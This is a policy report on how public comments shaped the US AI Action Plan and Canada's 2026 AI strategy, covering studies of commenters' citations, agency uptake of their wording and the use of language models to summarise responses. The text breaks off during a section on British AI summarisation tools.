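| Request | Who asked | Plan of July 2025 | Had the January order settled it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override state AI laws | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon, venture capital firms and trade associations | Limit some federal funding for states with restrictive AI laws | Partly. It opposed barriers to AI but did not mention state laws |
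| Speed up permits for data centres and power | All the main AI developers | Exempt more projects from full environmental review and consider a nationwide permit | No, though it fitted the goal |
| Change export controls on chips | Anthropic for stricter rules, Google and OpenAI for looser ones | Stricter enforcement and fewer loopholes | No. "Dominance" could justify either |
| Support open models | Meta, IBM, Cloudflare and some civil society groups | Encourage them | No |
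| Have the government test advanced models | Anthropic, Amazon and others | Test for national security risks, in partnership with developers | No |
| Protect copyright works from AI training | Nearly all individuals and many organisations | Nothing | No |
| Pass a national privacy law | Many organisations | Nothing | No |
| Adopt safeguards for high-risk uses | Civil society groups and many other organisations | No binding safeguards | Largely, by treating regulation as a barrier |

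The five requests the plan addressed all concern faster development or national security. The three it left out would have protected people from what companies do with AI or with their data. Some companies wanted parts of these protections too. IAPP found that even organisations that shared the administration's wish for faster development saw some need for safeguards. Many respondents also wanted a federal privacy law that would replace state laws, which could have given companies the single national standard they kept requesting.

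On copyright, some organisations sided with developers, arguing that the existing "fair use" doctrine, which permits some copying without a licence, should leave room for innovation. Trump agreed with them in his speech launching the plan. The plan itself adopted neither side's position and left the question to the courts. In Britain, a similar wave of comments helped to stop a government proposal, but OSTP had not made a proposal that American creators could block.

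### How much influence remains

Treating the January order as the draft would exaggerate the effect of the comments, because nearly every measure in the plan would count as a change and officials had plenty of other material. A bipartisan House task force had published 89 recommendations in December 2024. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026) notes that many of them match the plan, including those on computing power for researchers, AI education in schools and the testing of AI systems.

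The government was already working on data centres before Trump returned. Biden signed an order on AI infrastructure on 14 January 2025. The U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* records that it stayed in force until 23 July, when Trump replaced it with one of the orders that accompanied the plan. Companies that asked in March for help with construction were asking for more of something both parties supported.

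Dean Ball, the plan's main drafter, explains in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan* that agencies often wanted conflicting changes, and that the person who "holds the pen" decides between them. Ball held the pen for most of the process. *Navigating AI Policy* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025), another interview, discusses the limits on this power. Ball had to carry out the president's vision and find wording that would satisfy several political factions. He also received a flood of personal messages, some from people he had barely spoken to since high school, and could have heard the same idea from a dozen sources.

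Ball also had his own views on state AI laws. By his account, he had been at the White House for four months when he left in August, so he must have arrived after the comments closed. Carvão and colleagues cite an April 2025 article he wrote with two others, *How state AI regulations threaten innovation, free speech, and knowledge creation*, so he did not need Google or Meta to persuade him that state laws were a problem. The White House had also supported a congressional moratorium on such laws, which failed shortly before the plan came out. Companies had asked for federal action before these events, but they were also lobbying Congress directly, so it is hard to credit their comments with much influence.

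The best evidence that a comment affected the plan is in its proposals for faster permits. *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, a student paper by Dinesh at Georgetown University, compares the plan with comments from seven AI companies. Meta had asked for a nationwide Clean Water Act permit for data centres, so that developers wouldn't have to apply separately for each site. In the plan, the White House told officials to explore one. The idea is specific and rather obscure, and Trump's January order contained nothing like it.

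OpenAI had similarly asked for "categorical exclusions", which exempt whole types of project from a full environmental review under the National Environmental Policy Act. The plan proposed these, but IFP identified the same request as one of the main themes on infrastructure, so OpenAI was probably one of many that made it. Someone other than Meta may also have suggested the permit it asked for, and the government did not have to credit anyone for the plan's proposals.

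Dinesh goes further and argues that the similarities cannot be coincidence, because the law requires agencies to consider the comments they receive. But that duty applies to proposed rules, not to an RFI. The paper also credits Meta with the plan's support for open models, saying that no other leading AI company discussed them. OpenAI did discuss them, and IBM, Cloudflare and the think tank New America argued for them. New America said that openness makes AI systems safer and more innovative. Because several other respondents supported open models, the plan's agreement with Meta is weak evidence of Meta's influence.

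Written comments were a small part of the companies' efforts. According to Dinesh's figures, eight AI companies had spent about $301 million on federal lobbying since 2020, with Meta spending the most at $90.9 million. Much of this had nothing to do with AI. Of the 401 bills and resolutions that the companies reported lobbying on in 2024, counted once for each company that lobbied on them, only 84 mentioned AI or related terms in their titles. But the companies still had many opportunities besides their letters to make the same requests.

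An adopted request can be better evidence of influence if it went against the administration's likely preferences. The Biden administration had created an AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department. Trump's January order started a review of what agencies had done under Biden's AI policy, so the institute could easily have closed. Anthropic asked the government to preserve it, and several other respondents wanted it to have more money and authority. The administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the plan assigned it to test American and foreign models for security risks. The comments may have helped save it, but its work on Chinese models would also have appealed to an administration worried about competition with China.

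Companies had little success where they opposed the administration's priorities. The White House did not adopt their requests for looser export controls or mention the immigration reforms that Google wanted. It also emphasised "woke AI", which few organisations had raised but Trump had included in the first paragraph of his January order.

The comments therefore seem to have had little effect on the administration's goals but some effect on how it planned to reach them. Companies were in the best position to benefit because they knew which permits were delaying their projects and could suggest an exact remedy. The administration did not share the aim of the individuals who wrote about copyright, so even a detailed proposal from them would probably have failed.

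### One year later

White House officials expected agencies to carry out the plan within six to twelve months, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025). The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) checked the plan's 103 recommendations against public records on 27 August 2026, thirteen months after the plan came out.

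| Status | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Completed | 7 |
| Partly implemented | 54 |
| In progress | 9 |
| No public evidence either way | 33 |

Agencies had made the most progress on actions that only required them to publish a document or open a programme. An action counted as "completed" once an agency had produced what the plan asked for, such as guidance or a purchasing scheme, whether or not it had worked.

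The administration went beyond the plan on state laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered officials to identify state AI laws that the government might challenge, and in January 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national standard that would override some state AI laws but leave states their powers over matters such as child protection and zoning. This was close to what the companies had requested a year before.

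Companies also got a permit process intended to be faster. Two data-centre projects had entered the federal fast-track scheme, and the Energy Department had selected four federal sites for development. The Wilson Center found no evidence yet that permits were taking less time, and no completed data centres resulting from the plan. Export controls had changed less than the plan's language suggested, since the administration had made no major revisions to Biden's rules on advanced chips.

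CAISI had published tests of several Chinese models, including one test conducted with its British counterpart, though public records did not show whether other agencies used the results. The centre's independence later came into question. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, described how the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of the president's offices. By then the centre had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

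Security problems with new models led to policies that the plan had not set out. In June 2026 the government temporarily restricted foreign access to an Anthropic model after the company's partners reported ways around its safeguards. Whitford and Dress (2026) wrote in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* that the White House's approach to such weaknesses had "veered" from the plan and created uncertainty for companies.

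The administration still preferred agreements with companies to binding rules. In August it finalised a voluntary framework that asked developers to show the government powerful new models before release (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). At the end of September it announced an accord with the industry, and the vice-president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Anthropic and others had asked in 2025 for compulsory tests of models that might threaten national security. They could not easily compare that request with the voluntary framework, which the White House had still not published in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

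## What evidence respondents give US agencies

Companies may have influenced the AI Action Plan most on practical details, such as permits, that they understood better than officials did. A common view of regulation is that, more generally, industry prevails because it supplies the most information. If so, companies' comments on AI should contain more evidence than anyone else's, and agencies should adopt more of what companies suggest.

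Tran and colleagues (2026) counted the sources that commenters cited in US consultations on AI and found that businesses cited fewer than any other kind of organisation. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) studied federal rules on all subjects and found that agencies fairly often adopt commenters' wording. They did not measure whose wording agencies adopted.

### Counting citations

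Tran and colleagues looked for AI consultations after which the agency published a response, such as guidance or a report, and found 40, run by ten agencies. They collected 13,698 comments. Most of these were probably the 10,068 comments on the AI Action Plan, since NITRD published those and the researchers downloaded comments from NITRD. Their filters left 2,664 comments, including 709 from businesses. One of their regressions covers only 26 of the 40 consultations, perhaps because the filters removed every comment from the other 14.

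A Google language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then searched each comment for hyperlinks, footnotes and references, and extracted each citing sentence and its source. To test the model, the researchers marked the citations in 101 comments by hand. The model found about 90% of the citing sentences, and about 82% of the sentences it returned were correct. Over half of the 26,540 citations in the final data pointed to websites, including news articles and company blogs. Research articles made up 20%, government documents 19%, and laws and court cases 6%.

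Longer comments contain more citations, so raw counts would partly measure who writes the most. Tran and colleagues therefore used a regression to compare comments of equal length. Leaving out its adjustments for individual organisations and consultations, it is

log(expected citations) = *a* + *b* + 1.26 × log(length / typical length)

where *a* is the same for everyone and *b* depends on the type of commenter. For businesses *b* is zero, so *e*<sup>*b*</sup> is the ratio of another group's citations to those of businesses. For universities *b* is 0.876, which gives a ratio of 2.40. A business comment of typical length should contain about four citations, and a university comment of the same length nearly ten.

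| Commenter | Citations relative to business | 95% confidence interval | Expected citations at typical length | Research articles relative to business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.40 | 1.74 to 3.32 | 9.6 | 7.84 |
| Civil society | 2.32 | 1.83 to 2.95 | 9.3 | 3.47 |
| Public bodies | 2.15 | 1.29 to 3.59 | 8.6 | 5.56 |
| Trade associations | 1.67 | 1.33 to 2.08 | 6.7 | 1.15 |
| Businesses | 1 | – | 4.0 | 1 |
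| Individuals | 0.62 | 0.48 to 0.79 | 2.5 | 0.61 |

The differences among the top four groups could be due to chance, but all four clearly cited more than businesses. For research articles cited by universities, the paper gives a ratio of 7.84 in its text and 8.16 in a chart. The table uses 7.84, which matches the paper's regression results, and takes the rest of that column from the same regression. The expected number of citations is still low, at about 0.25 research articles for a typical business comment and about two for a university comment of the same length.

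There was no statistically significant difference in how much research trade associations and businesses cited, but trade associations cited laws and court cases about three times as often. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies write informally and leave the legal arguments to their associations. If so, looking only at company comments would understate the evidence industry gives agencies.

### What the citation counts leave out

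Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone offer little support for Wagner's theory of information capture. The volume of material companies supply matters more to that theory than how densely they cite, but the study has better evidence on citation density. In the regression, doubling a comment's length multiplies its expected citations by 2<sup>1.26</sup>, or about 2.4. A business comment twice as long as a university's should therefore contain about as many citations. Holding length constant is sensible for comparing styles of argument, but it removes the advantage of a company that can afford to write the enormous documents Holm and Goodwin describe in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*.

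Citations are also only one kind of evidence. A company may have no publication to cite when it describes its own costs, security incidents or tests of unreleased models, yet regulators may need this information most because nobody else has it. An artist's account of losing work to an image generator is evidence too, though it usually cites no sources. A response with many references may still add little if they all make the same point.

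The two-page minimum removed most individuals, who presumably cited less than those who remained. Some organisations may also be in the wrong group, because the software that assigned their industry codes was right for only 84 of the 100 organisations in a test.

Tran and colleagues go further and describe civil society groups as "honest brokers", the science policy scholar Roger Pielke's term for experts who widen the range of options before a decision-maker. They call businesses "issue advocates", who narrow it. The citations don't support this distinction, because a campaign group could cite thirty varied sources all to argue for the same ban, and the researchers acknowledge they did not record which policies commenters endorsed.

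### Preprints and self-citation

Much of the research that commenters cited was new. Of 4,451 citations to research articles, 1,867 (42%) were to preprints, which are papers that authors post online before peer review. Of the 921 different preprints cited, 401 later appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference, and some of the rest had had little time to do so. The share of preprints ranged from 26% for trade associations to 51% for civil society, but the differences were not statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for comment length and variation between individual organisations. An agency that refused to consider preprints would therefore exclude a good deal of evidence from every group.

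About half of business comments contained a self-citation, but no type of commenter differed reliably from another in citing its own work. Tran and colleagues had expected businesses to do this more than others, because an earlier study had found it in food companies' submissions on public health. Just 38 of the 779 commenters made 2,093 of the 3,817 self-citations (55%). They were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. Some may have high totals simply because they answered many consultations.

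The paper's figures show that universities cite their own research most often, although its discussion says businesses do. Of the research articles universities cited, 40% had an author from the same university, compared with 16% for businesses. When businesses did cite their own research, 64% of the citations were to preprints, compared with 39% for universities. Even so, universities' own preprints made up a larger share of all the research they cited (16%) than businesses' did (10%). The comparison is a little unfair to universities, since a law professor who cites a computer scientist at the same university counts as citing their own organisation.

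### How often agencies adopt commenters' wording

Citations show what evidence commenters supplied, but not whether an agency used it. To study agencies' use of comments, Spangher and colleagues collected 42.3 million comments, 17,198 proposed rules and 22,400 final rules from 44 federal agencies between 2016 and 2026. Their evidence on this question comes from a much smaller set. About 30.6 million of the comments went to the Federal Communications Commission, and the researchers have not yet matched those to rules, except in one proceeding used as a test. About 8.3 million comments to other agencies had text they could analyse.

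Language models split the rules into provisions, each containing one duty, permission or ban, and split the comments into separate claims. Software then looked for claims that addressed each provision. The researchers drew 1,000 of these matches, each pairing a claim with a provision that the agency had changed or added after the proposal. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini gave each pair one of four labels.

| Label | Meaning | Share of pairs |
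|---|---|---|
| Direct uptake | The final rule uses specific wording from the comment that the proposal lacked | 13.8% |
| Responsive | The final rule addresses the concern in the agency's own words | 15.8% |
| Topical only | Same subject, but no sign of influence | 35.0% |
| Opposed | The agency rejected the suggestion | 35.4% |

Direct uptake was more common for new provisions (26%) than for changed ones (11%). In one case, the Department of Agriculture's proposal had no provision on enrichment for captive birds. A commenter argued that the birds needed enrichment, and the final rule included a provision on it.

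Another case shows that an agency can borrow a commenter's wording without granting their request. The Federal Aviation Administration proposed a restricted area for aircraft. A commenter said a temporary flight restriction would be more suitable because the area would be active on fewer than 36 days a year. The agency kept the restricted area but limited it to 36 days a year, a number that may have come from the government's own description of its plans.

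The choice of pairs also affects the results. Agencies left more than six provisions unchanged for each one they modified, and the sample excludes comments that failed to change those provisions, which makes success look more common than it is among commenters in general. But it also excludes provisions that agencies deleted, so it misses commenters who got an unwanted duty removed.

### Using a language model as judge

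The study uses language models at almost every step, and small changes in their instructions can greatly affect the results. In the researchers' first test of using GPT-5-mini to match agencies' replies to comments, its results agreed with matches from an earlier study only 67% of the time. It tended to reject true matches in which the agency and the commenter took opposite positions. After the researchers added to the instructions that a reply can address opponents as well as supporters, agreement rose to 96%.

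Spangher and colleagues' check of the uptake labels is less reassuring. A person reviewed 70 pairs without seeing the model's labels, and confirmed 80% of the 51 that the model had labelled direct uptake. But the reviewer also found borrowed wording in most of the other 19. The researchers infer that the model does not overcount uptake. The reviewer may instead have been too ready to see it, because the researchers had highlighted the words each comment shared with the final rule, and two texts about the same provision nearly always share some.

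In a wider check of other labels, the reviewer agreed with the model's answer on 97 of 102 items, but could see that answer while deciding. According to the paper's main text, people checked 50 labels at each step, but the number given in its appendix is ten or fewer.

Fan and Yao's software identified 58 "light edits" among heavily discussed EPA requirements, but only 15 remained after they reviewed the edits by hand.

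Language models may also detect some kinds of argument more reliably than others. Spangher and colleagues asked several models to write the comments they would expect on 558 sets of proposed rules. In GPT-5-mini's comments, 60% of claims were about procedure, compared with 16% in real comments. Arguments from values made up 5%, compared with 27% in real comments, and arguments from personal experience 1%, compared with 6%. The study tested writing rather than judging, and newer models may do better. But a model with the same bias, used as a judge, might detect a borrowed deadline more easily than a borrowed argument about fairness, and a model that summarised comments for officials could make the same mistake.

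### Why measures of uptake differ

Differences in what the studies count explain most of the apparent conflict between these results and earlier findings that comments seldom change rules.

| Study | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *When Will They Listen?* | Issues that commenters raised on rules with a large economic impact | Agencies made changes on 42% |
| Love | Agencies' citations of comments | About one-third came with a change to the binding text |
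| Spangher and colleagues | Comments that agencies answered | Agencies agreed with 25% and partly agreed with 11% |
| Spangher and colleagues | Claims paired with changed or new provisions | The final rule adopted the wording or addressed the concern in 30% |
| Fan and Yao | All requirements in proposed EPA rules | Commenters addressed 5.6% |

Spangher and colleagues could link only about 18% of all comments to any agency reply. Agencies agreed fully or partly with 36% of those comments, which is close to Love's one-third. If agencies ignored the unlinked comments, they agreed at least partly with roughly 6% of all comments (36% of 18%).

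Fan and Yao's finding that most revisions affected requirements nobody had mentioned is also compatible with agencies often using comments. An agency could rewrite a hundred provisions for its own reasons and take wording from comments on five others. A study of only those five would show that comments mattered every time, even though they hardly mattered across all 105 revisions.

Commenters addressed about a fifth of proposed provisions in Spangher and colleagues' data, nearly four times the share that Fan and Yao found at the EPA. The studies also differ on how many provisions survive. Leahey's analysis on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog found that about a third of proposed obligations reached the final rule unchanged and that agencies removed most of the others. Spangher and colleagues used Leahey's instructions for extracting provisions and covered the same years, but found that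 49% survived unchanged and another 8% in modified form. Fan and Yao argue that Leahey's method can mistake rewritten provisions for dropped ones, which may explain the gap. The same mistake would also make the rewritten provision look like an addition, and Spangher and colleagues found the most uptake among "added" provisions.

### Whether industry's information pays off

Spangher and colleagues compared what different groups wrote about, though not how often agencies adopted each group's suggestions.

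| Group | Approximate number of comments | Most common concern | Share with that concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 7.7 million | Environment | 35% |
| Advocacy groups | 287,000 | Environment | 44% |
| Industry | 164,000 | Costs and other economic effects | 63% |
| Expert organisations | 95,000 | Health | 29% |
| Government bodies | 50,000 | Environment | 23% |
| Labour unions | 5,500 | Safety | 39% |
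| Law firms | 4,000 | Law | 67% |

They also report that about 30% of comments show specialist knowledge, including nearly one in ten of those from individuals. The 30% cannot describe all the comments in the table. Individuals sent about 93% of them, so the overall share would be only about 16% even if every organisation's comment showed specialist knowledge. The 30% may be an average across groups or come from a different sample.

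Spangher and colleagues say their data confirm Wagner's theory, because industry and law firms concentrate on costs and legal authority, subjects that agencies must address. Tran and colleagues found little support for the same theory. Neither study measured whether industry's information gave it more control over the result. Companies may write about costs simply because they would have to pay them, just as unions write about safety because their members could be injured.

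*The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking*, another chapter of Judge-Lord's study, hand-coded a random sample of 182 US rulemakings and found that tribal governments and community groups campaigning on environmental justice were among the least likely to get the changes they wanted. Better comments may still help. *Why Comment?* (Kinnard 2026) found that the Securities and Exchange Commission responded more to higher-quality comments from members of Congress than to comments from the most powerful members. But it measured responses by citations in the final rules, and agencies often cite comments without changing the rule's text.

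For AI, nobody can yet compare a group's evidence with its success in this way, because many of the consultations that Tran and colleagues studied have not led to a regulation.

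## Canada, 2025 and 2026: responses summarised by AI

The Canadian government consulted the public about its national AI strategy in October 2025, then used four language models to summarise more than 11,300 replies. It copied some of the models' text into the official report. It also published the replies, so outsiders could check the summary against them.

### A month to reply

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, announced an expert task force on 26 September 2025, according to the law firm Miller Thomson (2025). The public consultation ran from 1 to 31 October. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the industry department, asked 26 open questions under eight headings. Seven were about commercialising AI and helping Canadian companies grow, and three were about safety and public trust.

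ISED's official summary, *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026), counts about 64,600 answers, so the average respondent answered fewer than six of the 26 questions. ISED also received nearly 300 letters and policy papers that did not follow the questionnaire.

Of the respondents, 52% called themselves "interested Canadians", 19% chose "business representative", 13% academic or researcher, 4% government or regulator, and 3% industry association. Civil society had no category of its own, and ISED counted it under "other" (almost 6%) along with engineers, artists and librarians.

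Excluding the "interested Canadians", business and its associations make up about 46% of respondents. This is not directly comparable with the similar business share in the US and Australian consultations, because some of these people must have been giving their own opinions. Of all respondents, 22% described themselves as business or association representatives, but only 17% said they were replying for an organisation.

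### The task force and its critics

ISED lists 28 task force members, who wrote 32 reports between them. The table sorts them by their main job.

| Background | Members |
|---|---|
| Companies and investors | 12 |
| Business groups and start-up accelerators | 3 |
| Universities, including one student | 8 |
| Unions, Indigenous organisations, think tanks and other non-profits | 5 |

Business therefore had 15 of the 28 seats. The last group included one safety organisation, LawZero, founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. No member came from a human rights or civil liberties group.

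The task force started with only 26 members, according to the accountants' body CPA Ontario (2025). In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, the legal scholar Scassa describes how Black academics protested that the task force had no Black member, although biased AI systems are a particular risk to Black Canadians. The government then added a Black law student.

Civil society groups objected to the whole process. Their open letter, *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy* (2025), asked ISED to extend the deadline to 2 February 2026, make the task force more representative and rewrite the survey, which they considered biased towards business. They refused to take part until ISED did so. The Centre for Free Expression says it signed the letter along with about 40 other organisations and more than 120 individuals.

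The month allowed for responses was short, though Australia allowed about as long for its guardrails proposals in 2024. ISED can be criticised more fairly for applying its deadline unevenly. The public got no extension, but *Final Report to the AI Strategy Task Force* (Owen, 2026), by task force member Taylor Owen, is dated 22 January, although members were supposed to report in November.

Groups that joined the boycott kept their arguments out of the data that ISED was about to analyse. Other non-profits did write in. The digital rights group OpenMedia also ran its own survey, which drew 3,020 responses. OpenMedia reports in *Canada’s Consultation for AI Strategy Sidelines Public Interest* that respondents were more concerned about AI's risks than its benefits, though followers of a digital rights group are more likely than most Canadians to feel that way.

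### What ISED disclosed

The Canadian government had already used Microsoft Copilot to help summarise a 2024 consultation, according to Treasury Board of Canada's *Consultations on the AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service*. In December 2025, Global News reported that Solomon had confirmed an AI platform was translating and summarising the new replies.

ISED analysed the answers with SimpleSurvey, a Canadian tool that picks out keywords, topics and sentiment. It also built a "classification pipeline" from four language models: Cohere's Command A, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Google's Gemini Flash. The pipeline cleaned up the answers, sorted them into themes and subthemes, and produced summaries. ISED analysed the task force reports in the same way. Staff checked the work at several stages and, according to ISED, made sure the pipeline sorted answers correctly at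 least 90% of the time.

ISED was fairly open about its use of AI. It named the models, admitted using their text, and published the task force reports and a dataset of the public's answers. Scassa praises this openness and suspects that officials have already used generative AI on other consultations without disclosing it.

ISED left out most of what an outsider would need to repeat the analysis. The political scientist Attard-Frost notes in *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start* that ISED did not publish its prompts, its criteria for sorting answers or its procedure for checking them. Respondents could not opt out of having AI process their answers. ISED also did not say whether any data had left the country, although three of the four models came from US companies. Soltys's main demand in *To build AI trust, the federal government should show us its prompts* was that the prompts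 be published. The *DOCKET* study found that adding one instruction to a prompt greatly changed a model's results.

*Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*, an article on the technology news site BetaKit, pointed out a more basic omission, which is that ISED never said how many people held any of the views it reported. The summary opens its account of the replies by saying respondents "strongly emphasized" the need to attract, retain and develop AI talent. But ISED had asked what efforts were needed to "attract, develop and retain top AI talent", so anyone who answered that question could hardly avoid the subject.

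### BetaKit's keyword count

In *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation*, BetaKit's journalists tried to supply the missing numbers. They used software to find common words in the replies, grouped related words into four themes, and wrote a short program to count the entries that contained those words.

| Theme | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Economic growth | 35% |
| Ethical harms | 32% |
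| Environmental harms | 27% |
| Productivity | 21% |

BetaKit also reports that 35.6% of entries contained language about AI's economic benefits and 34.6% contained language about AI harms in general.

One advantage of a keyword count over ISED's summary is that anyone with the dataset and the word lists can repeat it and get the same answer. Another is that it shows concern about harm was common rather than confined to a few activists. But a count doesn't show what people thought. "Privacy" was one of the words for ethical harms, so a company's complaint that privacy law was too strict would have counted as a mention of harm.

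The wording of the questions probably influenced the results too. ISED asked how to keep research "ethically grounded" and how to improve the "business enabling environment". Respondents who repeated those phrases could have raised the counts for ethical and environmental harms, unless BetaKit screened the phrases out.

BetaKit's "entries" could be whole submissions or answers to single questions. It found more than 89,000 mentions of economic growth, an average of about 22 for each entry that mentioned growth if entries were whole submissions, or about four if they were single answers. Single answers seem more likely. In that case, the high figure for economic growth may partly reflect the seven questions on commercialisation and company growth.

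ISED's summary lists the major themes in the order of the questionnaire, so their position doesn't indicate their popularity. BetaKit misreads this order when it suggests that ISED exaggerated the public's interest in productivity by listing AI adoption second.

### The experts' disagreements

In *An Illusion of Consensus* (2026), the law professor Michael Geist made a similar comparison using the task force's 32 reports. He gave them all to ChatGPT and Perplexity, asked for the main themes and disagreements, and compared the results with ISED's summary. He found that the experts had been blunter than ISED's summary. They warned that Canada was slow, that its companies lacked capital and that reliance on grants could shield them from the market. They also disagreed about regulation, whereas ISED presented trust and safety as generally agreed.

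Geist checked one AI summary against two others, which could contain mistakes of their own. But BetaKit's *We read every submission from Canada’s AI task force*, for which a reporter read all 348 pages, supports the main point. Dan Debow, who chairs the business group Build Canada, wanted light rules and no revival of the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill that had lapsed in early 2025. Mary Wells, an engineering dean, wanted "red lines" for the most dangerous uses and an independent regulator to monitor the government's own AI. ISED's summary reports "widespread support" for ethical safeguards and streamlined regulation, which is vague enough to cover both positions.

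ISED's summary says several times that the government should be an early customer for Canadian AI, so Geist goes too far in saying that ISED did not engage with government purchasing as an alternative to grants. But the summary leaves out the criticism of grants, such as software executive James Neufeld's warning that they tie up talented people in "zombie" companies.

Scassa noticed the same softening within the summary. In the main text, respondents call for "meaningful regulation" and for strict rules on generative AI, with penalties. The conclusion mentions regulatory clarity, certification, audits and AI literacy, which Scassa considers a convenient consensus around what the government already planned. The conclusion does keep one strong demand, "strict liability laws", but only as a security measure.

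The language models may not be responsible for the softened disagreements, since officials have always written cautious summaries. Without the prompts and drafts, nobody outside ISED can tell whether the models softened them unprompted, officials asked for it, or someone edited the text afterwards.

### The People's Consultation

The groups behind the open letter set up their own consultation. According to Future of Good's *People’s Consultation on AI launched as antidote to Canada’s 30-day rapid sprint* (2026), it opened on 21 January, and people could take part through a basic submission, an advanced submission for experts, or a small community meeting. ICLMG, a civil liberties coalition and one of the organisers, objected in *Civil Society Launches People’s Consultation on AI* that AI rather than public officials was assessing the replies to the government's survey.

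The People's Consultation closed on 23 March with 65 submissions, 12 of them from community meetings. By then the open letter had 275 signatories, according to the organisers' email to the government, which Marita (2026) forwarded to a mailing list. Even people who cared enough to sign a protest letter seldom wrote a submission, as Olson's theory would predict, because writing one can take days rather than the minute it takes to sign.

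Future of Good's *People’s Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* (2026) describes several of the requests. The Canadian Muslim Lawyers Association wanted compulsory equity and human rights assessments of government AI, and transparency about its use in immigration, policing and national security. Participants at one community meeting suggested taxing companies that benefit from AI. Other people worried about losing their jobs. Several submissions mentioned a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, because OpenAI had deactivated the attacker's ChatGPT account over violent content without telling the police.

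The organisers sent everything to the government on 30 March. Soon afterwards Solomon described the strategy as "ready to go", so the submissions probably arrived too late to affect more than details.

### What went into the strategy

Prime Minister Mark Carney said in the 4 June announcement that the strategy was meant to improve the lives of all Canadians (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) claims to reflect the "voices", "concerns" and "ambitions" of those who took part in the consultation. The table compares the strategy with some of their requests.

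| Request | Who made it | Strategy of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More computing power under Canadian control | Public respondents and many task force members | A public supercomputer, and C$700 million more to give smaller firms access to computing |
| Capital for growing companies | Public respondents and several task force members | A C$500 million fund that can buy shares in AI firms |
| Government as a major customer | Public respondents and several task force members | Adopted |
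| Stronger privacy and online safety laws | Public respondents and some task force members | New laws promised |
| Binding rules for risky uses of AI | Public respondents and some task force members | No general AI law, but a certification programme and C$50 million for the AI Safety Institute |
| Consent and payment for creators | Public respondents | C$50 million to help creators use AI, but nothing on consent or payment |
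| Compulsory human rights assessments of government AI | People's Consultation | Not included |
| A tax on companies that benefit from AI | People's Consultation | Not included |

The government mostly funded the requests that helped the AI industry, while it answered requests for protection with a promise of legislation, a substitute that sounded voluntary, or nothing. The promised privacy and online safety laws could still matter more than any of the funds, because they would bind companies.

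There was no draft strategy, so none of these matches can count as uptake. BetaKit observed that ISED's summary echoed what Solomon and Carney had said before the consultation, including the need for Canadian computing power and better access to capital. But the order of priorities changed. Safety was fifth of the consultation's eight headings, while protecting Canadians is the first of the strategy's six pillars. Solomon had earlier promised not to "over-index" on preventing harm.

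The public's replies may have contributed to that change, but there are other explanations. The strategy cites surveys in which half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity and Canada ranks 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI. It also treats trust mainly as a way to get more people to use AI. Joelle Pineau, a task force member and chief AI officer of the model developer Cohere, had made that commercial argument, warning that public hostility would cause a "backlash" and waste investments.

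Cohere was well placed to influence the strategy throughout the process. Besides Pineau, the task force included Patrick Pichette, a partner at one of Cohere's investors, who asked the government to back national champions such as Cohere. ISED used a Cohere model to summarise the replies, and the strategy has a page praising Cohere and LawZero. The strategy clearly matches Pichette's request, but this is not much evidence of influence, because a government that wanted a Canadian model developer had few others to choose from.

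The treatment of open-source AI shows that a summary is a poor guide to what officials will do. In Digital Journal's *Ottawa collected input on AI. Now what?*, Elena Yunusov, who runs a non-profit, says open-source AI came up repeatedly in the experts' reports but hardly at all in ISED's summary. Four months later, the strategy had a whole section on open source. Officials may have read the reports themselves, or they may have planned that section all along.

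### The transparency consultation

The strategy left many details open, and ISED consulted again on some of them from 23 July to 23 September 2026. ISED's *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (2026) lists five subjects: detecting AI-generated content, telling people when they are dealing with AI, giving consistent information about AI systems, tracking serious incidents, and following what AI agents do. The last two could help governments notice dangers that individual users would not see.

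This consultation lasted twice as long as the first and came with a discussion paper, changes that addressed some of the earlier criticism. ISED also warned that it might use AI to process the replies, and promised to publish a report on them.

OpenMedia (2026) welcomed the process but argued that disclosure would not be enough. It wanted people to be able to refuse an AI decision and appeal to a human. It also objected to the regulator proposed in the government's privacy bill, C-36, because it would sit within a ministry whose main interest is attracting AI investment. The transparency survey did not cover the regulator's placement, which may affect how well any new rules work.

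### AI summaries in Britain and Australia

Britain has published better evidence about the accuracy of such tools. *Consult*, a page from the government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, describes a tool that sorts replies into themes and shows officials the results. The incubator tested it on a Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Human reviewers checked the themes it assigned, leaving them unchanged for 60% of responses and correcting the rest. The tool's overall F1 score was 0.76.

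An F1 score combines two measures. Precision, *P*, is the share of assigned themes that are right. Recall, *R*, is the share of the right themes that the tool managed to assign. Then

F1 = 2 × *P* × *R* / (*P* + *R*)

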